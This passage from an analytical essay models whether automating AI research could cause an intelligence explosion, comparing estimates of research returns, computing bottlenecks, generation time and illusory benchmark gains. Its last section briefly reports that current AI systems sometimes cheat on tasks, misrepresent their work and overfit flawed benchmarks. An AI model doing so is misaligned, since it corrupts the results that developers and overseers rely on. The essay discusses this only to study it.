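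The last step also scales r proportionally, since it assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If the author count makes the first value 10% too high, the final value is 10% too high as well. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the median of 1.2, with probability spread evenly on a log scale, so r has a 58% chance of being above 1. Correcting for a surviving share that halved, using the vision figures, would raise this chance to 64%, and correcting for one that doubled would lower it to 54%.

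In this model, r matters less than the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Forethought defines full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimates that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, r falls as software improves. At the median settings, the equations imply that the pace rises about 30% further before r drops below 1. If r started 12% higher, the pace would nearly double after the jump, and if r started 10% lower, it would rise about 5%. These differences are small compared with the 16-fold range for the initial jump. Forethought puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

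Chan and colleagues use a simpler calculation and get a faster acceleration. They use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that A currently doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The exact formula gives 15 months, because progress also speeds up within each doubling. Applying the vision corrections for the surviving share would give 12 to 21 months. The high λ makes more difference. Forethought uses λ = 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, and with that value and the same r, the wait is almost three years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump, even though Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

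In their supplement, Chan and colleagues discuss why the true r could differ from the estimates. One reason is that the estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how much the models cost to run. Forethought tries to correct for this in an appendix. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model only by a factor of two to four, which lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques that specifically reduce running costs raise r back to between 1 and 2.

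Chan and colleagues also think r could be too low because better researchers may be worth more than additional ones. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can do what one brilliant researcher can. They discuss where to draw the boundary of a field when measuring its input by a count, but not whether the papers behind the count hold up.

### Computing, parallel work and training time

Ho and Whitfill make a much larger correction to their own paper-based estimates. They suppose that research combines computing K and labour L as

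I = K^ε L^(1−ε).

If computing (K) is fixed, 1% more labour raises the input by only (1 − ε)%, so acceleration requires (1 − ε)r to be above 1. Their weight for computing, ε, is about two thirds, so (1 − ε)r is about a third of r, and central values of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6.

For computer vision, the result is 0.48 without a correction for the surviving share and between 0.44 and 0.54 with one. For the result to rise back above 1, the paper-based r would have to be too low by a factor of two. This would require the surviving share to fall 27-fold over the decade, for example from 60% to about 2%.

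Acceleration stops when the weight of computing reaches 1 − 1/r, which is 24% for an r of 1.31, 31% for 1.45 and 39% for 1.63. Estimates of that weight from OpenAI's budget start at 59%, above all three thresholds. If budget shares are good weights, correcting for illusory gains therefore cannot change whether acceleration stops.

Dividing by three assumes that the paper count tracks staff and computing together. If it tracks only staff, the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI imply a divisor of about four, because computing grew faster.

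Forethought reduces r by only a quarter for the same bottleneck. It argues that the most useful experiments are about as large as the leading models, which grew along with the supply of computing. Researchers therefore could not run many more such experiments each year, yet software still improved. In an earlier report, Forethought also argued that efficiency gains reduce the computing each experiment needs, and that AI systems could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.

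Chan and colleagues point out a weakness in the argument that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments with the same computing. Those gains also let developers train larger leading models. If experiments have to grow with those models, a fixed stock of computing runs no more experiments than before. If labour also cannot replace experiments at all, research input stays tied to computing, and even a very high r does not produce an explosion.

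Ho and Whitfill also object that the law of motion contains no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. With λ = 1 and no computing bottleneck, Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 900 times as fast overnight. Forethought's own settings give a factor of about 15, which is the product of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from having them think 30 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative equation by Philip Trammell in which too many researchers at a given level of software add little, but it is harder to fit to data.

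Time may also limit growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual equations hide the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The equations treat every improvement as if it helped with research immediately, but a new model has to be trained first. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

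A delay matters well before that limit. In the example with r = 1.45 and λ = 1, suppose that automated researchers improve only when a new model arrives, once every three months. Progress then takes 3.5 years to become ten times as fast, instead of 2.6. Lowering r to 1.31 would have about the same effect.

Forethought also considered retraining and found that it hardly changed the results, but assumed that developers could keep shortening training runs as progress sped up. Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length. Growth would then speed up while the generation time was falling, continue for a while at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off.

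The table compares these changes, one at a time, for the vision example.

| Assumption changed | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 2.6 years |
| Surviving share halved, 2012–2022 | 1.63 | 2.1 years |
| Surviving share doubled, 2012–2022 | 1.31 | 3.5 years |
| λ is 0.6 instead of 1 | 1.45 | 4.4 years |
| A new model only every three months | 1.45 | 3.5 years |
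| Efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of 9 | 0.82 | Never |
| Computing is fixed and has a weight of two thirds | 0.48 | Never |

Unlike the illustrative changes in the surviving share, the last two changes reverse the forecast. Illusory gains could still reverse a forecast that other adjustments have brought close to 1, such as Forethought's 1.2.

### Other tests for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold, but they think the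 gain has been rising.

Unlike the condition r > 1, this test can be applied before AI systems do all the research, but it still depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the Jones law, with the link from efficiency to capabilities held fixed, the required gain is inversely proportional to r. If r were 12% higher, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 13%. For it to fall to 9%, r would have to be about 1.6 times as high. Cunningham and colleagues do not use paper counts, so illusory gains in published work do not affect their input. The 9% is still weak because it relies on people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

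Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a unit of computing produces on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back. If only capability improves, the same computing has to cover more tasks and the automated workforce does not grow.

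The capability estimate comes from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the efficiency return of 1.07, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over the published range. Tadepalli cautions against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

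Tadepalli calculates both returns by dividing by the growth of research input, measured as the growth of laboratory staff, which is 0.86 a year in logarithms. The paper-based estimate for language models implies growth of about 0.58. Using that figure instead would raise the efficiency return to about 1.6 and the capability return to about 5.1. A forecast that is almost evenly balanced when staff is the input would then favour an intelligence explosion.

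In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for the growth of research input. But the simulations vary input growth only between 0.64 and 1.15, which excludes the paper-based figure. Including it would make the choice of input look more important. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so its results do not address the objection from Ho and Whitfill.

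Ord's argument limits what any of these tests can establish. An r measured over a few years describes only the levels of A that software has already passed through, and returns could rise or fall later. (Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is.) An r above 1 is evidence for an acceleration, but it cannot show how long the acceleration would last. The measurements are also noisy, and when r is near 1, a small error can change the prediction.

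### Whether automated researchers would produce illusory gains

Every forecast based on past papers assumes that something about human research carries over to AI systems. No one seems to have directly measured how often improvements proposed by AI systems survive a fair re-test. The right value of r depends on whether that share would rise, fall or stay the same as the automated workforce grows, and there are arguments for each.

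The first possibility is that AI systems would produce illusory gains at the same rate as humans, since they learn from human papers and the organizations that use them may judge them by the same benchmarks. If the share of gains that hold up stays at its latest human level, the right r is the one based on effective input, which is 1.63 in the illustration where the share halved. If the share keeps falling as it did for humans, the paper-based r of 1.45 is the better choice.

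The second possibility is that AI systems produce a lower rate of gains that do not hold up. An AI system does not need a publication to get a job, and it can tune a baseline that a human would neglect. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could remove bugs and design flaws from experiments before anyone runs them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems can predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

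Unlike checking claims more carefully, choosing better ideas would increase the share of AI systems' work that produces real improvements, because they would avoid ideas that would have failed. Raising the share from 30% to 100% would multiply effective input by 3.3. With λ = 1 and r = 1.63, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about six months instead of 2.1 years. But this gain can happen only once, since the share cannot exceed 100%, and it raises the starting growth rate without changing r.

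Re-testing an idea after developing it raises the share of claimed improvements that hold up by removing false claims, while the number of real improvements stays the same. Researchers benefit because they stop building on wrong results.

Re-testing may also take up much of a fixed supply of computing. In the invented image classifier example, giving the baseline as many trials as the new method would nearly double the computing needed. A laboratory can reuse a tuned baseline for many comparisons, but it has to tune again when the model or the data change. Automated labour makes re-tests easier to organise, but the training runs still need computing.

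The third possibility is a higher rate, because AI systems may become very good at satisfying flawed tests. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A larger workforce also makes more attempts, and even if all the attempts are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look better by luck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related outcome in which AI gets better at AI research benchmarks but not at other valuable work. If a company measures its progress with the benchmarks its AI systems optimise for, A may appear to accelerate while real progress slows.

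A higher but constant failure rate would lower the starting pace without changing r. A failure rate that rises with the size of the workforce is more serious because it reduces r. As with crowding among human researchers, if the share of gains that hold up is proportional to I^(−δ), r is multiplied by (1 − δ). In the human illustration, δ was 0.11, so the share fell by about 7% with each doubling of papers. If δ is 0.25 for AI systems, an r of 1.63 becomes 1.22. If δ is 0.39, each doubling of the workforce lowers the share by 24%, r falls to 1, and the acceleration disappears.

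An AI company could estimate δ by re-testing random samples of the improvements that its AI systems propose, before and after it doubles their number. If 40% held up at first, a fall to 37% would match the illustration for human researchers, and a fall to about 31% would be enough to stop the acceleration. Around 400 re-tests at each stage would usually detect the larger fall, but detecting the smaller one would take about 4,000.
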